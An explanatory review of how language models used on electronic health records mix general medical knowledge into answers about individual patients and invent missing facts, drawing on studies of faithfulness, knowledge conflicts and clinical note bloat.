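# How generative language models confuse a patient's record with general medical knowledge, and invent what the record does not say

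## Clinical notes, language models and two kinds of error

Clinicians and researchers use generative language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to extract facts from doctors' notes, answer questions about individual patients, draft new notes and suggest treatment. Two errors recur in these tasks, and Shekhar, Tiwari and colleagues (2023) described both in *Coupling Symbolic Reasoning with Language Modeling for Efficient Longitudinal Understanding*. A model may present general medical information as if it were true of the patient, for example by listing a drug that guidelines recommend among the drugs the patient takes. It may also invent an answer when the record contains none. In both cases the output tends to be fluent and medically sensible, so a reader has to check the record to catch the mistake.

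### What a patient's record contains

A clinical note is free text that a clinician, or a software tool acting for one, writes about a patient's care. The record is everything that hospitals, clinics and pharmacies have stored about one patient, including notes, test results, prescriptions and letters. A record in electronic form is called an electronic health record, or EHR. A US government guide, *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, describes the EHR as a digital version of the paper chart and lists its typical contents, which include diagnoses, vital signs, allergies, radiology images and billing information. This material can come from current and past doctors, emergency departments, laboratories, pharmacies, and school and workplace clinics. A record therefore has many authors, who wrote at different times and for different purposes.

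Some of this material is in defined fields and some is in prose. ONC's *United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI)*, the federal standard for the health data that American computer systems exchange, has separate classes for medications, allergies and clinical notes, and defines clinical notes as "narrative patient data". Software can tell from a medication field that someone entered a drug as a medication. When a drug is named in a sentence, software has to use the rest of the sentence to tell whether the patient takes it, the patient stopped it last year, the doctor considered and rejected it, or the patient's mother takes it.

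Many notes follow a layout known as SOAP, for subjective, objective, assessment and plan, which the physician Larry Weed devised decades ago. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, explains what belongs under each heading. The subjective part records what the patient or someone close to them reports, including the complaint that led to the visit, how it began and developed, past illnesses and operations, and family and social history. The objective part records what the clinician observes or measures, such as blood pressure, examination findings, laboratory results and scans. Stomach pain, for example, is a symptom and belongs in the subjective part, while tenderness that the doctor finds by pressing on the abdomen is a sign and belongs in the objective part. The assessment is the clinician's interpretation, which lists the problems in order of importance and may include a differential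 diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. The plan covers the next tests, treatment, referrals and advice to the patient.

The SOAP format has no fixed place for current medications. StatPearls allows them, and allergies too, under either subjective or objective. UW Pressbooks' *Outpatient SOAP Notes*, a University of Washington teaching text, tells students to write the patient's medications at the end of the subjective part if the clinic keeps no separate list, and to review allergies in case they need to prescribe. So the meaning of a drug name depends on where it appears in the note. In the plan, it may be a drug the patient has not yet started. StatPearls also points out that the format has no explicit place for time. A note describes the patient on one day, and a later reader has to work out what has changed since.

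### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a word at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and computes new probabilities for the longer text. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. It repeats this until the answer is complete. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

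The prompt is the text that the user gives the model. In clinical work, it usually contains an instruction or question and the source text, which is the part of the record or the consultation transcript that the model is to work on. A long record may not fit in the prompt, or may be mostly irrelevant, so many systems first use retrieval, which selects some passages of the record and puts only those in the prompt.

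A model can produce an answer that is not in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is probable after it, because the training text contained many questions with answers and a great deal about Darwin. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research center, describes how training makes such predictions possible. The model predicts the next word of a real text, a procedure compares the prediction with the actual word, and a small adjustment to the model's internal numbers, called weights, makes the correct word more likely next time. Parametric knowledge is what a model has learned in training and holds in its weights. For a model trained on medical books, journals and websites, it includes a lot of general medical knowledge, meaning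 statements about diseases and treatments that hold for patients in general, such as guidelines and lists of side effects. Developers then train the model further on instructions and good responses to them, which turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions.

When a patient's notes are in the prompt, the probability of each new word depends on the notes, the wording of the request and the model's weights together. Nothing in the finished sentence shows which of these made its words likely.

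### An invented patient

The record below is fictional. It is much shorter than a real one, but it contains the main difficulties.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Medication list | Lisinopril 10 mg once a day. Furosemide 40 mg once a day. |
| Clinic note, subjective | Here for follow-up of heart failure. More breathless on the stairs for two weeks. History: clot in left leg two years ago, apixaban. |
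| Clinic note, objective | Blood pressure 124/76, pulse 78. Both ankles swollen. Heart scan: ejection fraction 30%. |
| Clinic note, assessment | Heart failure with reduced pumping function. Fluid retention. |
| Clinic note, plan | Blood tests today. Clinic visit in two weeks. |
| Leaflet attached to the note | Standard drugs for heart failure with reduced pumping function include carvedilol, spironolactone and dapagliflozin. |

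In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that leaves the main pumping chamber with each beat, and in a healthy heart it is more than half. Lisinopril relaxes the blood vessels, which eases the heart's work, and furosemide makes the kidneys remove excess fluid. Apixaban prevents blood clots. Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, which slows the heart and protects it from stress hormones. Spironolactone and dapagliflozin help in other ways.

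The medication list is evidence that this patient takes lisinopril and furosemide. The leaflet is in the same file as the notes, but it contains no information about this patient.

Apixaban is harder because the note links it to a clot two years ago but leaves unclear whether the patient still takes it. Some people take such a drug for a few months after a clot and others for life, so medical knowledge cannot settle the question. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarizes records, proposes as future work that such software distinguish between drugs that have been ordered, administered, dispensed, reported by the patient as taken, and discontinued. If the status is still unclear, the design calls for the summary to show the uncertainty instead of listing the drug as current.

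The record has no entry on allergies, so they are undocumented, which means they are recorded as neither present nor absent. The patient may still have them. "No known allergies" is a finding that a clinician normally enters after asking, whereas a blank may mean that the patient has none, that nobody asked, or that the answer is in another hospital's system. A model asked about this patient's allergies should reply that the record does not settle the question, which is called an abstention.

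### Two errors about the patient, and one about medicine

Suppose a doctor asks a model for the patient's current medications and it answers "lisinopril, furosemide and carvedilol", but the record doesn't list carvedilol. Adding it is information confusion, because the answer presents general medical knowledge as a fact about this patient. Doctors do treat heart failure with beta-blockers such as carvedilol when the heart's pumping function is reduced. But that recommendation describes what these patients should usually receive, and an individual patient may not be taking the drug. The doctor may not have started it yet, the patient may have had a bad reaction to it or refused it, or another illness may rule it out. If the medication list is complete, the model's answer is false, and the patient might miss a drug they need because a doctor who believes they already take it has no reason to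 prescribe it.

Suppose a model is asked about allergies and the record does not mention them. Both "penicillin" and "no known allergies" would be inventions, though the second is easier to overlook because the phrase is common in real notes. Both are hallucinations, which here means statements in the output that the source text does not support. Heydari and Alavi (2026) observe in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* that researchers have not agreed on a definition, and studies differ on whether a reasonable inference counts. Under the broad definition, "this patient takes carvedilol" is also a hallucination. Information confusion is a narrower term that identifies the kind of content that replaced a fact about the patient.

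A model can also make a false statement about medicine itself. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that explains congestive heart failure as an illness caused primarily by lung infections. A reader can refute this with a textbook, without seeing any patient's notes. In another of the paper's examples, a model recommends amoxicillin for an infection although the patient's notes document a severe penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin is a penicillin and a good drug for many infections, so a reader can see the error only by checking the notes. Kim and colleagues class both examples as medical hallucination, which they define as any misleading medical content that a model generates. For work on records, it helps to separate the two kinds of error, because a check against medical literature would catch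 the claim about lung infections but not a false claim that "this patient has no known allergies".

### Faithful to the source, or true

Researchers who study generated text distinguish faithfulness from factuality. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source, whether or not the source is right, and factuality as agreement with the real world, whatever the source contains. An answer can be factual but unfaithful. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input text says Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998, the correct year.

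Likewise, if the invented patient stopped furosemide last week and nobody updated the list, "takes furosemide" is faithful but false. "No known allergies" would be a lucky guess if the patient has none, true but still unfaithful. Lisinopril is also a common drug for heart failure, so a model could produce its name from parametric knowledge alone and be both faithful and right. A correct entry therefore doesn't prove that the model drew on the medication list.

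Faithfulness is easier to check than factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) relays the argument that judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas a judge of hallucination can compare the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarizing clinical text, applies this comparison strictly. Its instructions tell the checking model to treat the document as the only source of truth and forbid it to use clinical knowledge, common sense or plausibility. In the sample verdict, "history of diabetes" fails because the document does not explicitly mention diabetes.

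A statement can fail this kind of check and still be medically correct. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) study the summaries that physicians write when a patient leaves the hospital. They also refuse to count plausibility or outside knowledge as support, but they add that an unsupported statement may reflect a physician's synthesis of the evidence, or information from outside the documents that the model received. Retrieval can also leave a true statement unsupported. If a system passes the clinic note to the model but leaves out the medication list, "takes lisinopril" has no support in the source text, even though the full record supports it.

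### Contradicting the source, or adding to it

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) divides unfaithful statements into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something that nobody can verify against it. "The patient does not take furosemide" contradicts the invented record, while "The patient is allergic to penicillin" adds to it. A checker can point to the line that a contradiction conflicts with, but has to search the whole source to confirm that an addition is not there.

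Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use the same two terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, somewhat differently, to classify hallucinations by where the material came from. Their example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London, which also mentions a rival, Sadiq Khan. One machine summary called Khan a former mayor. They class this error as intrinsic because the name and the office both appear in the article, but not in that combination. Another summary added the year of the election, 2016, which is not in the article. They class this addition as extrinsic and, because it is correct, also call it a factual hallucination. They do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations.

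"This patient takes carvedilol" can be an intrinsic or an extrinsic error under their definitions, depending on the prompt. If the prompt includes the leaflet, the model may have attached a drug from the leaflet to the patient in the record, which is an intrinsic error. Without the leaflet, the statement can come only from parametric knowledge, so the error is extrinsic. In the survey's terms, the sentence is an addition in both cases, or a contradiction if the reader takes the medication list to be complete.

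Maynez and colleagues are willing to accept additions that are true and improve the summary. This is defensible for news, since a correct year helps the reader and anyone can look it up. It suits a medication list poorly, because the doctor reading the list usually cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one, and asked for it to learn what the record contains.

### Precision, recall and F1

Much of the research concerns extraction, which is the conversion of free text into defined fields such as a list of current medications. Studies of extraction report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of reported items that are right, and recall is the share of true items that the system reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum).

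If the correct list for the invented patient is lisinopril and furosemide, an answer of lisinopril, furosemide and carvedilol has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.80. An answer of lisinopril alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of about 0.67. The first answer scores higher even though it includes a drug the patient does not take, but F1 does not measure clinical harm. The three measures also handle the allergy question poorly. When the record documents no allergy, recall is zero divided by zero, and so is precision if the model correctly reports none, so a study has to count correct abstentions separately.

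## How general medical knowledge enters an answer about one patient

A model that answers "lisinopril, furosemide and carvedilol" for the invented patient produces all three names by the same next-word procedure, although only the first two are on the medication list. In mathematical notation, the probability of each next word is

p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; weights)

Here yₜ is the word at position t, the vertical bar means "given", and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the words the model has already written. Each patient has a different prompt, but the model uses the same weights for all of them because its training ended before it received those prompts.

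The model gives each candidate word a single probability, which does not separate the influence of the notes from that of the weights. Even a programmer who can see the probabilities therefore cannot tell from them where "carvedilol" came from. The words already written also affect the probabilities. After "lisinopril, furosemide and", the sentence needs another item. The medication list has no third drug, but medical texts often mention carvedilol with heart failure, so a model trained on them will tend to give it a high probability.

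Developers cannot simply switch this knowledge off, because the model needs it to interpret the note. The invented example record does not explain that apixaban prevents clots or that an ejection fraction of 30% is low. Errors arise when the model uses the same knowledge to fill in something that only the record could establish. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for organizing patient records for AI systems, explains that a model cannot recover a fact that nobody supplied by writing fluently, but it may still write a coherent answer from a partial record, which makes it hard for a reader to tell what the record left out and the model filled in.

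### A toy calculation

The numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose that 80% of patients with this kind of heart failure take a certain drug, and that a clinic's medication lists omit a drug the patient really takes one time in ten. Suppose also that the lists never include a drug the patient does not take. Among 1,000 such patients, the counts are:

| | Drug on the list | Drug not on the list | Total |
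|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Does not take it | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The drug is missing from 280 lists, and 80 of those belong to patients who take it. A patient whose list lacks the drug therefore has an 80/280, or about 29%, chance of taking it. Bayes' rule gives the same result: 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.29. A reader who looked only at the diagnosis would still estimate 80%.

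This difference can reverse the answer. A program that always writes the more probable statement would write that the patient takes the drug if the probability is 80%, and that the patient does not if it is 29%. How far the estimate should fall depends on how complete the clinic's lists are, which is not in any guideline. If the lists omitted half of the drugs that patients take, the probability would be 67%, and if they omitted one in a hundred, it would be about 4%. If the doctor wants to know only which drugs are on the list, the 80% is irrelevant.

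A language model does not carry out this calculation, and its word probabilities are not estimates of how many patients take a drug. But there is reason to expect it to give a missing entry too little weight. The words "heart failure" in the prompt make the names of heart failure drugs more likely, while a drug's absence from a list adds no words to the prompt. The usual scoring methods also tend to give models more credit for guessing than for abstaining.

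### Setting the prompt against the weights

Researchers study the two influences by making them conflict. They ask a model a question with no accompanying text, to get the answer its weights produce, and then ask it again with a text that contradicts that answer.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used 1,294 questions to test whether models follow a passage that conflicts with their own answer. Of these, 249 were about drug doses and came from UpToDate, a reference website for clinicians. The researchers changed the dose in the source passage by fixed multiples, from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and made similar changes to sports records, dates and names. The models of that time tended to follow the passage. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, its final answer matched the passage 61% of the time. When only the passage was right, GPT-4o kept its own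 wrong answer 4% of the time. Claude Opus adopted a wrong passage about half as often as GPT-4o and accepted a correct one about as often.

One of the dose questions shows both influences. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 when it had no passage. With a passage that gave 30 mg it answered 30, and with one that gave 45 mg it answered 45. When the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 again. Across the dataset, models adopted the passage's figure less often the further it was from their own answer. They also adopted it less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability cut adoption by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject and the model.

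That is a reasonable way to read a reference book, where 300 mg is probably a misprint. In a patient's record, an unusual dose may be what the doctor needs to see, and the same tendency could replace it with the usual one. Dose questions were also the hardest for GPT-4o when the passage was correct, with 86% answered correctly compared with 94% of all questions.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used whole web pages instead of altered figures. Its 920 test cases were built from 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Each case has one page that agrees with the scientific evidence and one that contradicts it. The models answered with no page, with either page alone, and with both pages in either order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the eight models.

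| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

Meditron3-8B is a version of the Llama model with further training on medical text. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the cases it got wrong with no page, it still got 38.3% wrong when given the correct page, which they call over-reliance on parametric knowledge. Of the cases it got right with no page, it got 31.9% wrong when given the incorrect page. The Llama model's rates were 66.5% and 58.7%, so in this pair the model with medical training was more often corrected by the correct page and less often misled by the incorrect one.

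The paper concludes that over-reliance is the more likely failure, but the two percentages are calculated from different sets of cases. Meditron3-8B was wrong without a page in fewer than one case in five, so its over-reliance errors amount to about 7% of all 920 cases. The incorrect page turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of all cases.

*HealthContradict* also scores answers differently from how a doctor would want for work on records. The prompt told the models to answer from the text they were given, but the scoring measures factuality, so a model that followed the prompt and repeated the incorrect page was marked wrong. The over-reliance rate is the more relevant of the two for judging faithfulness to a record.

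Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far a text can override what a model learned in training. They took 203 questions that compare one treatment with another, along with the clinical trial reports that experts had used to answer them. Then they replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the conclusion that the original trials supported, as if the replacement were a real treatment. The models could answer "uncertain", but even when the prompt urged them to be skeptical, the swap raised the share of such answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

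The models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments when the trial reports were left out of the prompt. They therefore had some of the relevant knowledge in their weights, but the reports overrode it. The models' written reasoning sometimes showed traces of this conflict. One model, for example, suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material. With the reports in the prompt, up to 80% of responses about toxic substances contained no sign that anything was wrong.

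This seems to conflict with *ClashEval*, in which GPT-4o reverted to its own answer when given an absurd dose. One likely reason for the difference is that the model had learned another dose for olanzapine in training, whereas it would have learned no figure for how well a toaster lowers blood pressure. Repetition may also matter, because a trial report names its treatment many times, whereas *ClashEval* changed a single fact.

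### How the task changes the effect

Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025) argue that earlier findings seemed inconsistent partly because the tasks called for different kinds of knowledge. They kept the facts constant and varied the task. They first identified questions that a model answered the same way however the prompt was phrased, then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, the plausible contradiction would attribute them to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

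When the task was to copy out the sentence that answered the question, contradictions between the passage and the model's own knowledge made almost no difference. When the model had to answer from the passage alone but could not just copy, every model did worse with a contradictory passage, despite the instruction to disregard its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points between agreeing and absurd passages.

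The reverse instruction, to disregard the passage and answer from the model's own knowledge, also failed. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its own knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the passage was absurd. Repeating the passage in the prompt made the models rely on it more, which helped when the answer was supposed to come from the passage.

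If this carries over to clinical notes, general knowledge should influence a model's answer less when the model is asked to copy the lines of a medication list than when it is asked to state what the patient takes. Stating what the patient takes often requires judgment, as with apixaban in the invented record, and a model cannot make that judgment without some medical knowledge.

### Traces inside the model

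A model's internal computation may show whether a word came from the prompt or from prior knowledge. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns every word into a long list of numbers. For *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), researchers trained models to answer from either the prompt or prior knowledge, depending on the instruction. In each model they found one layer in which a single direction, a particular weighted combination of those numbers, encodes which source the answer follows. Adjusting the value along that direction moves the model toward the prompt or toward its prior knowledge. The same direction also worked in versions of the model without this training, which suggests that the training did not create the mechanism.

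Other work traces an answer back to particular words in the prompt. Models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the word the model is about to write. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research that found that some heads specialize in using the prompt and others in using what the model has memorized. MechLight, a method from *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), selects a head by its contribution to the answer and highlights the words that the head drew on.

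For the invented patient, a tool of this kind might show whether "carvedilol" depended on a line in the notes, the attached leaflet or neither. Its designers worked in a simpler setting, with a small set of known candidate answers, such as one from the passage and one from the model's memory. The tool also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies selling closed models do not usually give customers.

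Mo and colleagues used a related technique to follow the word "toaster" through an altered trial report. They trained a simple classifier to tell everyday objects from real treatments using the numbers that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct computes for them, then applied it to each mention of "toaster". The classifier placed the word among the objects at first, but consistently among the treatments after about six mentions. The full shift did not occur when the researchers scattered the word through random sentences from trial reports, so medical surroundings alone do not explain it. This case study covers one word in one model, but it shows general knowledge active at the start of a text and displaced as the text goes on.

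### Changing the facts about a patient

The conflict experiments set one general claim against another, such as two different maximum doses of olanzapine. The invented case has no such conflict, because the weights hold no fact about this patient and the medication list just doesn't include carvedilol. The experiments show that both sources affect an answer and identify conditions that change their relative influence, but they don't estimate how often a model would add carvedilol to this patient's list. Experiments that alter or test facts about individual patients come closer to such an estimate.

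In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. The stories in a pair are nearly identical, but the second has different key evidence that makes a competing disease the correct diagnosis. After diagnosing the first story correctly, GPT-5 wrongly gave the same diagnosis for the second 51.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.0%. GPT-5 diagnosed both stories correctly in only 15.8% of all pairs. In more than a third of its errors, its reasoning ignored the changed evidence completely.

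Chen and colleagues attribute this to strong prior associations between symptoms and common diseases, which they think grow stronger in more capable models. Their design does not fully isolate that cause. Most of the second story still fits the original disease, so a model could go wrong by weighing the patient's symptoms badly, even if it did not rely too heavily on those associations. The stories are also synthetic, and the researchers made them difficult on purpose by choosing cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable at the outset. Physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% valid.

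*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) changed one detail at a time in 1,001 real admission notes for intensive care patients, for example raising a heart rate from 89 to 120. Eight models predicted whether the patient would die in the hospital. A single change reversed the prediction 4.4% of the time on average in the full notes, and 21.9% of the time in short versions that contained only vital signs and demographic details.

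A reversal is not always appropriate, since one abnormal pulse need not change a patient's outlook. A better test is whether the predicted risk moved in the direction a clinician would expect, which it did in 67% of cases with the full notes and 88% with the short ones. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the rest of a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. Some dilution is proper, because the rest of the note is also evidence about the patient, but dilution does not explain why the risk so often failed to move in the expected direction. The task was prediction, and a model that gives a heart rate too little weight in a prediction might still copy it correctly into a summary.

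*MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) is the closest test of information confusion. It uses 2,015 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. Qu and Färber generated statements that were medically true or false, and that the patient's record did or did not support. They made true but unsupported statements by replacing an item in a true statement with a closely related one that was absent from the record. In one example, the patient takes omeprazole for acid reflux, but the statement names a different class of drug that doctors also use for reflux. A model had to decide whether each statement was medically true and whether the record supported it.

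Each of 13 openly available models labeled between 20.5% and 40.9% of true but unsupported statements as true and supported. Qu and Färber had trained all 13 on examples of this task, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain the errors. Extra medical training did not help much. The three models that had it made this error on 24% to 25% of the statements, while the best general models made it on about 21%. Llama-3.3-70B, which had the highest overall score, still accepted 21.2% of them.

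Qu and Färber reduced the error rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 28.2% to 18.2% by training it directly against this confusion. They gave it pairs of true statements about the same patient, only one of which the record supported, and adjusted its weights to favor the supported one, with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. In all of these tests, the model judged a sentence that the researchers had supplied, so the results measure how readily a model accepts a drug that is missing from the record. A model that writes its own medication list may add such drugs more or less often.

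## Choosing the text the model reads

The invented patient's file contains a leaflet that names carvedilol, so a model could add the drug to the medication list without drawing on medical knowledge stored in its weights. Real records contain a lot of general text like this. Clinicians insert lists of side effects, the risks they explain before a patient consents to a procedure, discharge advice and reminders of what guidelines recommend. These passages mention the same drugs and illnesses as the notes about the patient.

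Colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, is a known side effect of immune checkpoint inhibitors, a group of cancer drugs. A doctor's note may mention colitis because the patient has it, or only to warn that the drug can cause it. Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *irAE-GPT*, used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to find side effects of these drugs in the records and trial reports of 442 patients, and they list such warnings among the difficulties they faced. The models found most of the side effects that experts had identified, but their precision was only moderate, and warnings may explain some of the false reports. The models also had trouble telling whether the drug had caused a condition that the patient did have.

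Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, asked an early version of GPT-4 to list side effects and their treatments from 4,762 notes about 293 patients who had received CAR-T therapy, which turns a person's own immune cells against a cancer. For 25 patients, the model listed "Transfuse for Hb<7,plt<10k" as a treatment. This is a rule for giving blood or platelets if the patient's counts fall below those levels, and it does not show that anyone gave a transfusion. For 48 patients, the model listed "no transfusions needed today" as a treatment. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

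### Where the text in a note comes from

Epic's record system, which many US hospitals use, tracks whether text in a note was typed, copied or inserted automatically. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) used this information to analyze 23,630 progress notes, the daily updates that hospital staff write about a patient. Staff had typed only 18% of the text and copied 46%. The other 36% came from templates and automatic links.

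The 36% is not all general text. A conference abstract on the same notes, *How Original? Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, explains that the inserted part includes the patient's own laboratory results and vital signs as well as template wording. (Its figures differ slightly, at 18%, 50% and 33%.)

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) analyzed 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon and found similar shares among residents (doctors in training). Attending physicians, the senior doctors, copied much less.

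| Notes | Typed or dictated | Copied | Templates and automatic insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital progress notes (Wang and colleagues) | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Intensive care, residents (Grattan and colleagues) | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Intensive care, attending physicians (Grattan and colleagues) | 26% | 17% | 57% |

Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, and the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

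Copied text usually describes the right patient but may be out of date. Grattan and colleagues compared the copied passages in 173 residents' notes with orders, test results and the log of drugs that nurses had given. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Another 28% contradicted the other records, and 11% were out of date. One outdated passage described the team as stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, although staff had since restarted it. A model that repeated this passage would match the note but misstate the patient's current treatment. Outdated statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text.

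### Removing templates and repeated passages

*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a program that deletes templates and repeated passages from the record before a model reads it.

For each note, Epic's database lists the templates the author inserted and the earlier notes the author copied from. TRACE starts from these lists. The database does not mark which characters came from which source, and authors often edit what they insert, so TRACE has to find the matching passages. It compares the note with one source at a time using the Ratcliff–Obershelp algorithm, which finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then repeats the search in the text before and after that run, and so on with whatever remains.

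TRACE then joins matches that only blank space separates and ignores any match shorter than 50 characters. It deletes the passages that came from templates. For copied passages, it keeps the first occurrence and deletes the rest. Here is an invented example:

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Template | Common side effects of lisinopril include cough and dizziness. Patient reports: (blank) Call us if you faint. |
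| Finished note | Common side effects of lisinopril include cough and dizziness. Patient reports: cough at night. Call us if you faint. |
| Note after cleaning | cough at night. Call us if you faint. |

The shared opening is about 80 characters long, so TRACE deletes it. This removes the word "dizziness", which a model might have taken for one of this patient's symptoms, but it also removes "Patient reports", so the cleaned note no longer makes clear that the cough is the patient's own complaint. The closing advice is just over 20 characters long and stays.

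A second step catches text that the database lists miss, such as text in notes written outside Epic. TRACE splits all the notes into sentences and paragraphs, ignores capitalization and spacing, and considers only pieces with at least 50 characters, not counting spaces. If a piece appears in more than five patients' notes, TRACE treats it as a template and deletes it. If a piece repeats within one patient's notes, TRACE keeps only the first occurrence.

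The five-patient rule assumes that common wording is general, but common wording can also state a fact about a patient. "The patient has no known allergies to medications, foods or latex" is long enough to qualify and could easily appear in many patients' notes. TRACE would then delete this documented fact from all of them. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for standard phrases in physical examination forms, which may record real findings.

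Keeping only the first copy of a statement leaves it under the date when someone first wrote it, which makes outdated information easier to recognize. But it also deletes later copies, including any that a doctor checked and meant as confirmation.

### What the cleaning changed

To check the deletions, two physicians reviewed passages without knowing whether TRACE had selected them or they were random. They judged that the notes' authors had written between 0.3% and 6.6% of the characters in the passages TRACE selected, compared with 15% to 24% in random passages of the same length. In 100 notes with hand-marked templates, TRACE found 86% of the text in template passages of 50 characters or more.

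TRACE removed 47.3% of the text in the full records of 1,000 patients, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. It would have removed 49.0% with a minimum length of 25 characters and 45.1% with a minimum of 75.

Copied passages made up 77% of the flagged text, another 3% was both copied and templated, and the remaining fifth or so was purely template text. Template wording made up 62% of the average set of patient instructions and 59% of discharge instructions, but only 16% of the average progress note.

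Cahoon and colleagues then tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could extract 13 items, such as cirrhosis and high blood pressure, from the notes of 276 liver transplant patients, and 7 facts about childbirth, such as the type of delivery, from the notes on 100 deliveries. TRACE had shortened the transplant notes by 24% and the obstetric notes by 31%. Average F1 rose by 0.004 for the transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for the deliveries. That fall is well within the loss of 0.05 that the researchers were willing to accept, although they set the limit after seeing initial results.

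Removing general text did not detectably change specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom the model correctly reports as not having it. If the model had often mistaken that text for facts about the patient, removing it should have reduced false positives and so raised specificity. These findings are therefore evidence against the idea that removing general text fixes information confusion.

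The evidence is indirect because the study did not count confusion errors or test medication lists. Its prompt also instructed the model to use only what the notes stated or strongly implied, which may already have prevented some confusion. TRACE leaves short general sentences in place, so the test did not remove all general text. Even with a record free of general text, the model would still have the medical knowledge it learned in training. The cost savings are a clearer benefit. Cahoon and colleagues project that a large hospital running one query per patient encounter would save $1.0 million to $13.6 million over three years, depending on the model.

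### Why similar passages may not be the right ones

Besides cleaning the text, many systems use retrieval. A common method converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then selects the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

Suppose a doctor asks, "Which drugs for heart failure does this patient take?" The leaflet in the invented record begins "Standard drugs for heart failure", which closely resembles the question. The medication list contains the answer, "Lisinopril 10 mg once a day. Furosemide 40 mg once a day", but shares no words with the question. A good system may still rank the list highly, since it can associate lisinopril with heart failure. But it ranks passages by resemblance, and general text about a topic often resembles a question more than the patient's own data do.

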